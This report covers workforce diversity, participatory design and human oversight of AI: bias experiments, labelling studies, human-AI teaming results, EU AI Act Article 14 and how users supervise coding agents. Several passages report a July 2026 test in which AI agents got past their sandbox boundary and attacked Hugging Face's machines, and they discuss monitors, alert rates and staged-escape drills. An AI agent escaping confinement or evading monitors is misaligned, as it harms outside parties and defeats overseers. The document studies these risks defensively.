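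Experiments on hiring separate these explanations, but their results conflict. Moss-Racusin and colleagues (2012) sent 127 American science professors the same application for a laboratory manager's job, randomly assigned a man's or a woman's name. The professors rated the man as more competent and offered him a higher salary. Williams and Ceci (2015) described equally strong candidates for a professorship to 873 academics, who preferred the woman by about two to one. Neither experiment involved an AI company or a real hire. The gap in AI is well measured, but it is still uncertain how much of it comes from unfair hiring.

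### An experiment with 400 engineers

*Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2020) is the best test of whether diverse engineers write less biased software. About 400 machine learning engineers each wrote a program to predict people's scores on a mathematics test from the kind of information on a job application. Roughly four-fifths of the engineers were taking a university course, and 60 were freelancers. Each program predicted scores for 20,000 people whose real scores the researchers already had, producing 8.2 million predictions in total.

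The researchers assigned the engineers at random to four groups:

- One group got training data with a realistic flaw, in that the people in it did not represent the population.
- Another got representative data.
- A third got the flawed data and a short reminder that algorithms can be biased.
- The fourth got the flawed data, the reminder and a plain-language paper on how to correct for an unrepresentative sample.

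Within each group, the researchers also varied the reward for good performance. To check for discrimination, they had the programs assess pairs of candidates who were identical except for their sex.

Better data reduced bias far more than anything else. About two-thirds of the benefit came directly from the data. The rest came from the engineers, who worked longer and responded more to rewards when they had good data, presumably because each extra hour improved their results more. The reminder made predictions more accurate, mainly by making them less erratic, but did little to reduce bias. The technical paper helped engineers who understood and used it. Most did not follow its advice, and their programs were worse than those of engineers who had received only the reminder.

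Women, engineers from minorities, and engineers who scored low on a test of implicit bias did not write less biased programs than other engineers. This counts against the idea that a company can make its software fairer simply by replacing some of its engineers. VentureBeat's headline, *Columbia researchers find white men are the worst at reducing AI bias*, gives the opposite impression, though the article reports that individuals were about equally biased.

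Cowgill and colleagues did find that the prediction errors of two men were more likely to resemble each other than those of a man and a woman. Averaging the predictions of a man and a woman was therefore more accurate than averaging those of two men, as one would expect from the diversity prediction theorem.

Averaging two engineers' predictions helps more when their errors are less correlated. If their errors have the same variance v and correlation r, the error of the average has variance v(1 + r)/2. With hypothetical values, averaging removes a tenth of the variance when r is 0.8 and two-fifths when r is 0.2. But if both engineers' programs underrate women by five points, so does the average, whatever r is. Mixing engineers therefore reduces the errors that differ between them but not the bias they share, which in this experiment came mostly from the data.

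The researchers did the averaging themselves, whereas engineers on a real team talk to each other and usually settle on one design, so they would lose some of the independence that made averaging useful. The sample was 71% male and only about 5% Black or Latino, which makes the results for those groups less certain. Still, random assignment and objective test scores make the study much stronger evidence on biased software than any comparison of companies.

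### What inventors choose to work on

Cowgill and colleagues gave every engineer the same task. In a real company, staff also help decide which tasks are worth doing, and their backgrounds may matter more there. In *Who do we invent for?*, Koning, Samila and Ferguson (2021) studied that choice in medicine, using software to analyse the text of every US biomedical patent filed from 1976 to 2010, more than 440,000 in total. Patents from all-female teams were 35% more likely than those from all-male teams to focus on women's health. If 20 in every 100 patents from all-male teams did so, 27 in every 100 from all-female teams would.

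The difference lasted for decades and appeared across research areas, so it does not come only from women working in fields such as gynaecology. Koning and colleagues estimate that equal numbers of male and female inventors would have produced thousands more inventions for women. But nobody assigned people to teams at random, and a company that already wanted to work on women's health might have recruited more women. The estimate also assumes that new female inventors would choose the same kinds of subjects as existing ones.

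By analogy, a different mix of AI engineers might build different products rather than less biased versions of the same ones. An engineer who cares for a disabled parent may propose a tool that nobody else on the team thought of. The analogy is weakest for frontier models, because a general-purpose model is one product for everyone and a few executives set its direction. Staff who build applications on top of it have more freedom to choose what to build.

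### Who decides what is toxic

Data labellers' judgements go straight into the training data, though labellers do not choose the products. Toxicity detectors, which flag abusive comments online, learn from examples that people have marked. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2022), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues asked 641 Americans to rate 15 posts, and then 173 people to rate about 600 posts. People with more conservative views, and those who agreed more with racist statements, were less likely to mark anti-Black language as toxic and more likely to mark African American English, a dialect, as toxic. Kumar and colleagues (2021) surveyed 17,280 people and found that LGBTQ people, young adults and people who had experienced harassment were more likely than others to call a random comment toxic.

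Companies often keep only the majority verdict, which can turn small differences between labellers into large ones in the data. Suppose three labellers, drawn at random from a pool, vote on whether a comment containing a veiled threat is toxic. If a fifth of the pool would recognise the threat, the comment gets marked as toxic about 10% of the time. That rises to 50% if half would recognise it, and to about 90% if four-fifths would. Labellers who understand the threat will usually be outvoted if they are a minority of the pool.

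Two studies examined how a model's output depends on whose judgments it learns from or predicts. Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues (2022) had three groups of Americans (African American, LGBTQ, and people who were neither) rate the same comments. The groups differed in how they rated comments that mentioned those identities. The researchers then trained a separate model on each group's labels and compared the models' scores. In *Jury Learning* (2022), Gordon and colleagues built a system in which a moderator chooses the makeup of a simulated jury and a model predicts how such people would vote. When practitioners chose their own, more diverse juries, 14% of the verdicts changed.

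These studies give the clearest evidence that taking part in AI development changes the product. It is harder to judge whether the change is an improvement, because toxicity, unlike the answer to a mathematics problem, has no true value to measure against. PRISM similarly showed that the ranking of chatbots depended on who rated them. A company still has to decide whose judgement should count when groups disagree. Sap and colleagues' results also suggest that recruiting by sex or race alone is crude, since people of the same race differ in the beliefs that predicted their ratings.

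### What happens to outside advice inside companies

Changing who labels the data changes a model because the company has already decided to use the labels, but advice from outsiders has an effect only if managers accept it. Groves, Peppin and colleagues (*Going public*, 2023) interviewed nine people at AI companies and three outside experts between September 2022 and January 2023. Most viewed public participation favourably, and they knew many methods for it, but few could describe using one. The most common practice was to ask outside specialists, rather than members of the public, whether a product was easy to use.

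The interviewees described several obstacles:

- **Cost:** participation takes time and specialist skills, and its benefits are hard to put into numbers. One person thought making language models truthful was a higher priority.
- **Isolation:** nobody was clearly responsible for the work, and people who tried it seldom learned from colleagues who had done it before.
- **Fear of exploitation:** some staff held back because they could not do it well and did not want to use marginalised people as decoration.
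- **Secrecy:** publishing the methods might give away valuable information or attract criticism.
- **Lack of context:** participants could discuss a specific product usefully, but found it hard to discuss a general model with countless uses.

One interviewee was told to "go back and get a different answer" from participants. Groves and colleagues conclude that participants had no decision-making power and little lasting effect on the companies. Twelve interviews are too few to show how common this was. Most interviewees already had an interest in participation, so other companies may well do less. The interviews also predate Anthropic's and OpenAI's consultations on their models' rules.

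Researchers outside industry do not give participants much more say. Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023), in *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, reviewed 80 papers that called their own approach participatory and interviewed 12 of the researchers who wrote them. They examined why each project involved people, who took part, how they did so and what they could decide. Most projects consulted people on particular settings but did not let them make the main design decisions. For example, the designers of a system that flags pupils at risk of dropping out might ask teachers how many alerts a week they can handle. Teachers would have much more power if they could choose to spend the money on home visits instead.

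Many of the researchers wanted to give people more power but ran out of time or money. Some therefore used proxies for the people affected, such as a person who speaks on a group's behalf or an algorithm that imitates its preferences. Proxies take less time and money, but nobody can tell from a proxy alone whether the group would have objected to the project.

The most recent comparison is *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025). Kallina and colleagues read 56 guidance documents from 29 public bodies, campaign groups and other non-commercial organisations to see why the documents recommend involving people. They then surveyed 130 people who build AI and interviewed ten of them. The table lists the reasons given in the guidance and the researchers' judgement of how far current practice could deliver each.

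| Expected benefit | Organisations citing it (of 29) | Estimated contribution of current practice |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing decision-making power | 26 | Very low |
| Understanding where and how people will use the system | 26 | Medium, for a limited group |
| Anticipating harm | 22 | Medium, for a limited group |
| Public understanding and trust | 16 | Very low |
| Outside scrutiny and monitoring | 15 | Low, for a limited group |

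The "limited group" is mostly people who bring in revenue. Of those surveyed, 58% had involved end users. While 28% said their system affected the general public, only 4% had involved the public. At least six in seven of the systems that affected the public were therefore built without public involvement. Similarly, 32% said their system affected people who did not use it, but only 11% had involved such people. Whether a system affected a group was not significantly related to whether the company involved that group.

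Companies also tended to consult people late in development. The usual methods were prototype tests (42%) and usability tests (41%), which took place after the system's purpose was fixed. None of the ten interviewees had chosen that purpose together with users or other people it affected. Eight described possible conflicts between commercial interests and what participants might say. One had identified serious risks to a vulnerable group and found that management cared only about bad publicity.

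Most respondents came from an online research panel, and the sample was largely male and British, so it is weak direct evidence about frontier developers. The results agree with Groves and colleagues' interviews, but recruiting people with an interest in involving stakeholders probably made practice look better than it is. The results also suggest that legal requirements could help, since the 28% of respondents who involved people to meet such requirements ranked that reason second in importance among those they gave. Kallina and colleagues propose that the law should require companies to report, at the start of a project, how they agreed its purpose with the communities it would affect. Two of Groves and colleagues' interviewees pointed to medical devices in the United States, where regulators expect companies to involve patients.

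### Catastrophic risk

No study has tested whether a more diverse workforce lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe. No such catastrophe has happened, so researchers cannot compare accident rates between companies, and the experiments on bias measured errors that companies can count and correct. Cowgill and colleagues' finding about overlapping errors offers a possible mechanism, since engineers who make similar mistakes might also overlook the same danger. But predicting a test score is very different from noticing that an AI agent is hiding what it does. The experiment also found that bad data affected everyone's work, and a lack of knowledge about a new kind of failure may similarly affect the whole field.

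Demographic groups differ more clearly in their attitudes to AI than in the errors they make. In the Pew Research Center's 2024 survey of AI experts, 63% of the men but only 36% of the women expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. A developer that hired more women might therefore have a more cautious staff, but this inference is weak because women who choose to work for a frontier developer may be more optimistic than those who do not. Cautious employees would also have to persuade managers worried about falling behind a rival.

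For catastrophic risk, a person's independence from the company may matter more than their sex, nationality or training. In July 2026 staff at Hugging Face found and contained the intrusion before OpenAI noticed anything suspicious. They had their own machines to protect and no stake in the success of OpenAI's test. This supports letting outside evaluators watch such tests more than it supports changing whom the developer hires.

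## Human-centred design: standards, field projects and experiments

In July 2026, OpenAI's engineers first noticed suspicious activity six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended. A more varied team watching the same screens might have noticed no more. Human-centred design would start with what the people watching can see, what else they have to do during the shift, and whether they may stop a test without asking permission.

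### The ISO process, applied to a monitoring tool

The International Organization for Standardization sets out the process in ISO 9241-210, which it last revised in 2019. A team first makes a plan that includes time and money for work with users, and then carries out four activities. Suppose a frontier developer wants a tool for the engineers who watch AI agents during hacking tests (the details are invented):

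1. **Understand the context of use.** Designers sit with the engineers through several shifts. They find that one person covers 1,000 agents at night and also repairs broken test machines.
2. **Specify the users' requirements.** The team writes requirements that it can test. For example, an engineer must notice within ten minutes that an agent has reached the internet, and must be able to cut it off within one.
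3. **Produce design solutions.** The designers start with paper sketches. They move on to a prototype that groups similar alerts and has one control for disconnecting every agent.
4. **Evaluate the design.** Night-shift engineers use the prototype during a staged escape, at night, with their usual repairs to do.

Suppose five of eight engineers see the alert in time but only two disconnect the agents. The other three want a manager's approval, because stopping a test wastes a day's computing. A better screen would not help them, so the team has to go back to the requirements and add that the engineer on duty may stop any test. Under ISO 9241-210, teams repeat earlier steps in this way until the design meets the requirements.

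The standard covers how a team works but sets no safety level that a product must reach. It rests on expert consensus, so it is evidence of professional opinion, not of results. The participation it requires goes no higher than consultation on Arnstein's ladder.

### Unions that helped to design computer systems

Scandinavian trade unions wanted workers to have more power than that. Around 1970 the Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers' Union started a project with the computer scientist Kristen Nygaard, because employers were bringing in computers to plan production and the union knew too little to bargain over them. Nygaard's team first expected to write reports, but instead helped workers at several factories study the systems in their own workplaces. The team counted only later action by the union as a result of the project. Local agreements on new technology followed, and a national agreement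 in 1975 gave workers a right to information about planned systems.

Even with bargaining, workers could only accept or resist the systems suppliers offered. In the UTOPIA project (1981–85), Nordic graphic workers' unions and a group of researchers tried to design a better system of their own for laying out newspaper pages on a screen. Typographers found written specifications of little use, so the researchers built a mock workstation from plywood, paper and projected slides. The typographers laid out pages on it as if it were real, and stopped whenever a step got in the way of good work. The Stockholm newspaper *Aftonbladet* tried software that used some of the project's ideas, but the product had little commercial success.

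Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues (2025), in *Participatory AI*, take two ideas from this tradition. The first is mutual learning, in which designers learn how people work and those people learn what the technology could do. The second is to treat a computer as a tool that a skilled worker controls, whereas most designers of the time treated workers as parts of a system. Elmqvist and colleagues think both ideas apply again now that AI automates intellectual work. But like Suresh and colleagues, they deal mainly with the layers above the foundation model, because no community process could realistically influence training that can cost more than a billion dollars.

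Strong unions and protective labour laws also supported the early projects. Employers had to take a typographer's objection seriously because the union could act on it. If people who test an AI product today object to it, most can only stop using it.

### Shneiderman's two scales

Engineers used to assume that more automation meant less human control. The scale by Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank (1978) has ten levels, from a person doing everything to a computer acting alone and ignoring the person. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, replaced the single scale with two in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), one for automation and one for human control. A bicycle has little automation and gives the rider a lot of control, while an airbag works automatically and gives the driver none. A phone camera scores high on both, because software sets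 the focus and exposure while the photographer frames the picture, sees a preview and deletes bad shots.

Shneiderman cites the Boeing 737 MAX as an example of excessive automation. Its software repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down because of a faulty sensor reading, and Boeing had not told pilots that the software existed. Two crashes killed 346 people.

These examples show that high automation and high control can go together, but the camera is an easy case because anyone can judge a photograph at a glance and a bad one does no harm. An agent that changes 400 files overnight gives its user far more to check than a preview can show, and some of its actions, such as sending an email, cannot be undone. A user's control over an agent depends on how quickly she can judge its work and how much of it she can reverse. Shneiderman supports his approach to design with cases rather than experiments.

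### A food charity's allocation rule

The most complete field project on shared design took place at 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh. Shops and caterers contact the charity when they have surplus food, a staff dispatcher chooses an organisation to receive it, and a volunteer drives it there. A dispatcher might place more than 100 donations on a busy day and often chose whichever recipient was convenient, so 20% of the organisations received 70% of the donations.

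*WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes how stakeholders in a charity that distributes donated food decided how an algorithm should weigh need against distance when recommending recipients. Donors are often in wealthier areas, so sending food to the nearest organisation saves volunteers driving time but favours places that need it less. Over a year, the researchers worked with 23 participants drawn from the charity's staff, recipient organisations, volunteers and donors. They paid participants $10 an hour, and 15 completed every individual session.

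Each participant answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two organisations should get a donation. The options differed on eight factors, including travel time, the poverty rate of the area and the time since the last delivery. Software then estimated how much weight the participant gave to each factor. Participants could also write their own scoring rule. When the 15 compared the two versions, ten chose the software's and five chose their own.

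The way people expressed their preferences could change the result. One employee wrote a rule that favoured poorer areas, but gave more weight to travel time when she chose between paired options, because the pairs reminded her of her daily work. She kept the version learned from her choices because she thought it was more realistic.

For each donation, every participant's model ranks all the possible recipients. Under the Borda rule, the top-ranked of m recipients gets m − 1 points from that model, the next gets m − 2 and so on down to 0. All participants but one thought that groups should have different amounts of influence, and on average they gave staff 46 votes in 100, recipient organisations 24, volunteers 19 and donors 11. The table shows an invented case with three possible recipients, in which the members of each group agree.

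| Group | Votes | Ranking | Points for A | Points for B | Points for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 46 | A, B, C | 92 | 46 | 0 |
| Recipient organisations | 24 | B, C, A | 0 | 48 | 24 |
| Volunteers | 19 | B, A, C | 19 | 38 | 0 |
| Donors | 11 | A, B, C | 22 | 11 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | | 133 | 143 | 24 |

B wins because no group ranks it last, even though groups with 57 of the 100 votes prefer A. The dispatcher then sees the twelve highest-scoring organisations, with each group's average ranking, and makes the final decision.

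The researchers ran the finished rule on 1,760 donations that dispatchers had already placed between March and August 2018. *WeBuildAI* gives these results:

| Measure | Dispatchers | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality between organisations (Gini index; 0 = all get the same, 100 = one gets everything) | 68 | 42 |
| Donations going to the half of organisations that received least | About 5% | About 20% |
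| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

Choosing recipients at random gave a Gini index of 32, so greater equality alone was easy to achieve. The algorithm combined it with shorter trips and more food for poorer areas, which was harder. However, these results came from a simulation. In practice, a dispatcher might pass over the top recommendation, sometimes for good reasons based on information the algorithm lacked, such as which organisation bakes peach pies.

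The comparison also cannot show that participation caused the improvement, because Lee and colleagues did not test a rule written by engineers or staff alone, which might also have beaten the dispatchers. What people learned from participating is better evidence for it. Staff had assumed that volunteers cared most about driving time, but found that some gave equal weight to recipients' needs. Staff also discovered that they disagreed among themselves about whether to favour larger organisations. Most participants trusted the charity more afterwards, but one volunteer trusted it less because she saw how little weight its staff gave to poverty.

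### When people and AI decide together

Almost all the participants in Pittsburgh were glad that a person made the final decision, but experiments suggest that this arrangement often gives worse results than leaving the decision to either the person or the AI, whichever is better at it. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It expressed each difference in performance as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores. If scores typically vary by 10 points, a g of −0.23 means the combination scored 2.3 points lower than the person or AI it was compared with.

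| People with AI, compared with | Effect (g) |
|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 |
| The better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The better of the two, on tasks with a fixed set of choices | −0.27 |
| The better of the two, on tasks that create something, such as a text or image | +0.19 (could be chance) |
| The better of the two, where people beat the AI | +0.46 |
| The better of the two, where the AI beat people | −0.54 |

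In one of these experiments, people looking for fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone, the AI 73%, and people who saw the AI's answer 69%. On another task, identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task can also tell when to overrule the AI. People who are worse than the AI often overrule it when it is right.

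Simple arithmetic shows why checking gets harder as AI improves. Suppose an AI gets 90 of 100 cases right, and a reviewer corrects four of its ten mistakes but wrongly overrules five of its 90 right answers. Accuracy falls to 89%. In general, if the AI is right with probability a, the reviewer corrects a share c of its mistakes and spoils a share f of its right answers, checking raises accuracy only when:

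(1 − a) × c > a × f

If the same reviewer checks an AI that is right 99% of the time, accuracy falls to about 94%, because there are fewer mistakes to correct and more right answers to change wrongly. Accuracy counts all errors equally, but they are seldom equally serious. For example, an engineer who halts nine harmless tests to prevent one break-in has done her job well, even though her accuracy is lower.

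More recent work partly confirms the 2024 result. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall loss or gain in studies from 2022 and 2023. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalyses the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and finds that most of the experiments gave people no chance to learn from their mistakes. It also finds tentative evidence that human–AI combinations did better when researchers told participants how their decisions had turned out.

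The largest update is by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, which covers 420 papers on generative AI. People working with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.35). Results were better when the person and the AI did different parts of a task, which suggests that dividing the work may be wiser than having a person check all of it. But only 54 of the 451 experiments measured the AI alone, so the −0.35 comes from a small part of the evidence. Smaller experiments reported larger benefits, which may mean that experiments with disappointing results went unpublished. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

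### Automation bias

People often rely too much on a machine's output and discount evidence against it, a tendency that researchers call automation bias. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of error that result. In an error of commission, someone acts on wrong advice, as when a doctor prescribes the dose that faulty software suggests. In an error of omission, someone misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. An engineer may be making an error of omission if she assumes that her AI agents are behaving because no alert has appeared.

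The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment with 2,784 people, who corrected fewer of an AI's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. Participants with a more favourable attitude to AI also corrected fewer. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) adds that people skip checks most when they have a lot to think about. Missed errors have worse consequences with AI agents, because later steps can build on them.

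Evidence supports some remedies. People rely less on an AI if they have to give their own answer before seeing the AI's. Explanations help when checking the AI's answer is much easier than solving the problem, but otherwise they can make people trust the AI more. Each alert in the monitoring tool should therefore link to the few log lines that triggered it. A paragraph from the AI explaining why everything is fine might do harm.

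### Oversight rules and Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Many laws and policies rely on a person to catch an algorithm's mistakes. The policy scholar Ben Green examined 41 of them in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argues that because people cannot do what these policies ask of them, the policies make things worse. An agency can defend a faulty or unjust algorithm by pointing to the official who reviews its output. If something goes wrong, that official takes the blame for a system she did not choose.

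Green would require an agency to justify an algorithm before adopting it and to show by experiment that its proposed form of oversight works. The public or its representatives would then have to approve both. This is demanding, and defenders of oversight rules can fairly reply that an imperfect check may still stop some harm while the agency collects evidence. A human reviewer can also listen to someone whose circumstances the software never recorded. But neither point justifies skipping tests of the system because a reviewer is in place.

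The European Union's AI Act includes such a rule. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard or reverse its output, or decide not to use it;
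- stop it safely.

Article 26 also requires an organisation using such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The EU has postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring. For AI inside products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, they will apply from 2 August 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

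Article 14 is better than many of the policies Green criticised, because it places duties on the designer and covers automation bias. But being aware of the bias is a weak defence against it, and the article does not specify what share of errors an overseer must be able to catch. A provider could comply by supplying a clear screen and a stop button, even if tired staff never press the button. A staged test like the one in the ISO example would show whether they press it, and companies have until the new dates to run such tests.

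The article covers high-risk systems that a provider puts on the market or into service, so it would not have applied to OpenAI's internal test.

### How users supervise AI agents

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, by default asks for permission before it runs most commands or changes a file. Users approve 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Claude Code auto mode* (2026). That figure alone does not show whether users are careless, since most requests may be harmless and someone who reads each one could also approve 93%. A developer could tell careful users from careless ones by inserting harmless but obviously wrong requests and counting how many each user refused.

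Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows how supervision changes with experience. New users let the agent act without asking in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for beginners. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That may be better supervision, because each intervention reflects a judgement. The higher interruption rate may also mean that they gave the agent harder tasks, which go wrong more often. The figures do not measure how many harmful actions either group prevented.

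People can monitor AI agents directly only while they can keep up with the output. OpenAI's agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in July 2026, and a person spending ten seconds on each would have needed more than 24 eight-hour shifts to review them. Developers therefore use software to choose what people look at, but the software can raise many false alarms. If 70 of 70,000 messages discuss an attack, and a monitor catches 90% of these but also wrongly flags 1% of the rest, the engineer receives about 760 alerts, of which 63 are real and the other eleven-twelfths are false alarms. *Trusting the Tool* notes that false alarms often lead people to stop using a warning system.

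Anthropic's automatic mode replaces many permission requests with a second AI model that blocks risky actions. In the company's own test, this model missed about 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. The model may still catch more than a person who approves nearly everything, but Anthropic did not test people on the same cases.

People cannot check every action when agents are fast and numerous, but they can still control what the agents are able to reach. Before a test, an engineer has time to confirm that no route leads to the internet, and can require a human decision for the few irreversible actions. Anthropic found in 2025 that its staff's agents asked for permission 84% less often when they worked inside a sandbox, a sealed-off part of the computer, which leaves people more time to consider each request. But the July test also had a boundary, and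 the agents got past it. Someone has to attack the boundary before the agents do, and an automatic control should shut the test down when any traffic crosses it, without waiting for an engineer to read an alert.

### People who are not users

ISO 9241-210 uses the term "human-centred" instead of "user-centred" because a system also affects people who never use it, but most of the process collects evidence from users. How well this protects other people depends on how closely their interests match those of the users. Pilots want to land safely as much as their passengers do, so testing the 737 MAX software with pilots who knew about it would have protected both. Police officers have less in common with residents of the streets that a crime-prediction tool flags, so testing the tool with officers is less likely to protect those residents.

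The Pittsburgh project falls between these cases. The clients who ate the food took no part, partly because the charity had no contact details for them. In the simulation, more food still went to poorer areas because the participants cared about the clients' needs. The clients had to rely on that concern, and could not have objected if staff and volunteers had agreed to put short journeys first.

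People subject to automated decisions usually have little influence over them, even when an agency explains how its software works. In *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems*, Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga (2025) argue that these explanations are often too technical, cover only the model, and give people no way to act on what they learn. For example, a driver wrongly fined for parking because a camera misread her number plate gains little from a chart of the factors behind the fine. She needs to know that the camera made a mistake and where to send a photograph that proves it.

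Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, gave workers no way to warn one another about bad clients, so researchers created Turkopticon, where workers could rate clients. Murray-Rust and colleagues describe how it helped workers find better jobs and act together.

AI agents widen the gap between the people who use a system and the others it affects. The user who grants an agent permission gets the finished work, while a stranger's server may be damaged. Improving the user's interface doesn't give that stranger a way to stop the agent. The team designing the monitoring tool could add one by requiring that any outside organisation under attack can reach the engineer on duty within minutes. Security staff from a company like Hugging Face could then join the staged escape and test whether anyone answers.
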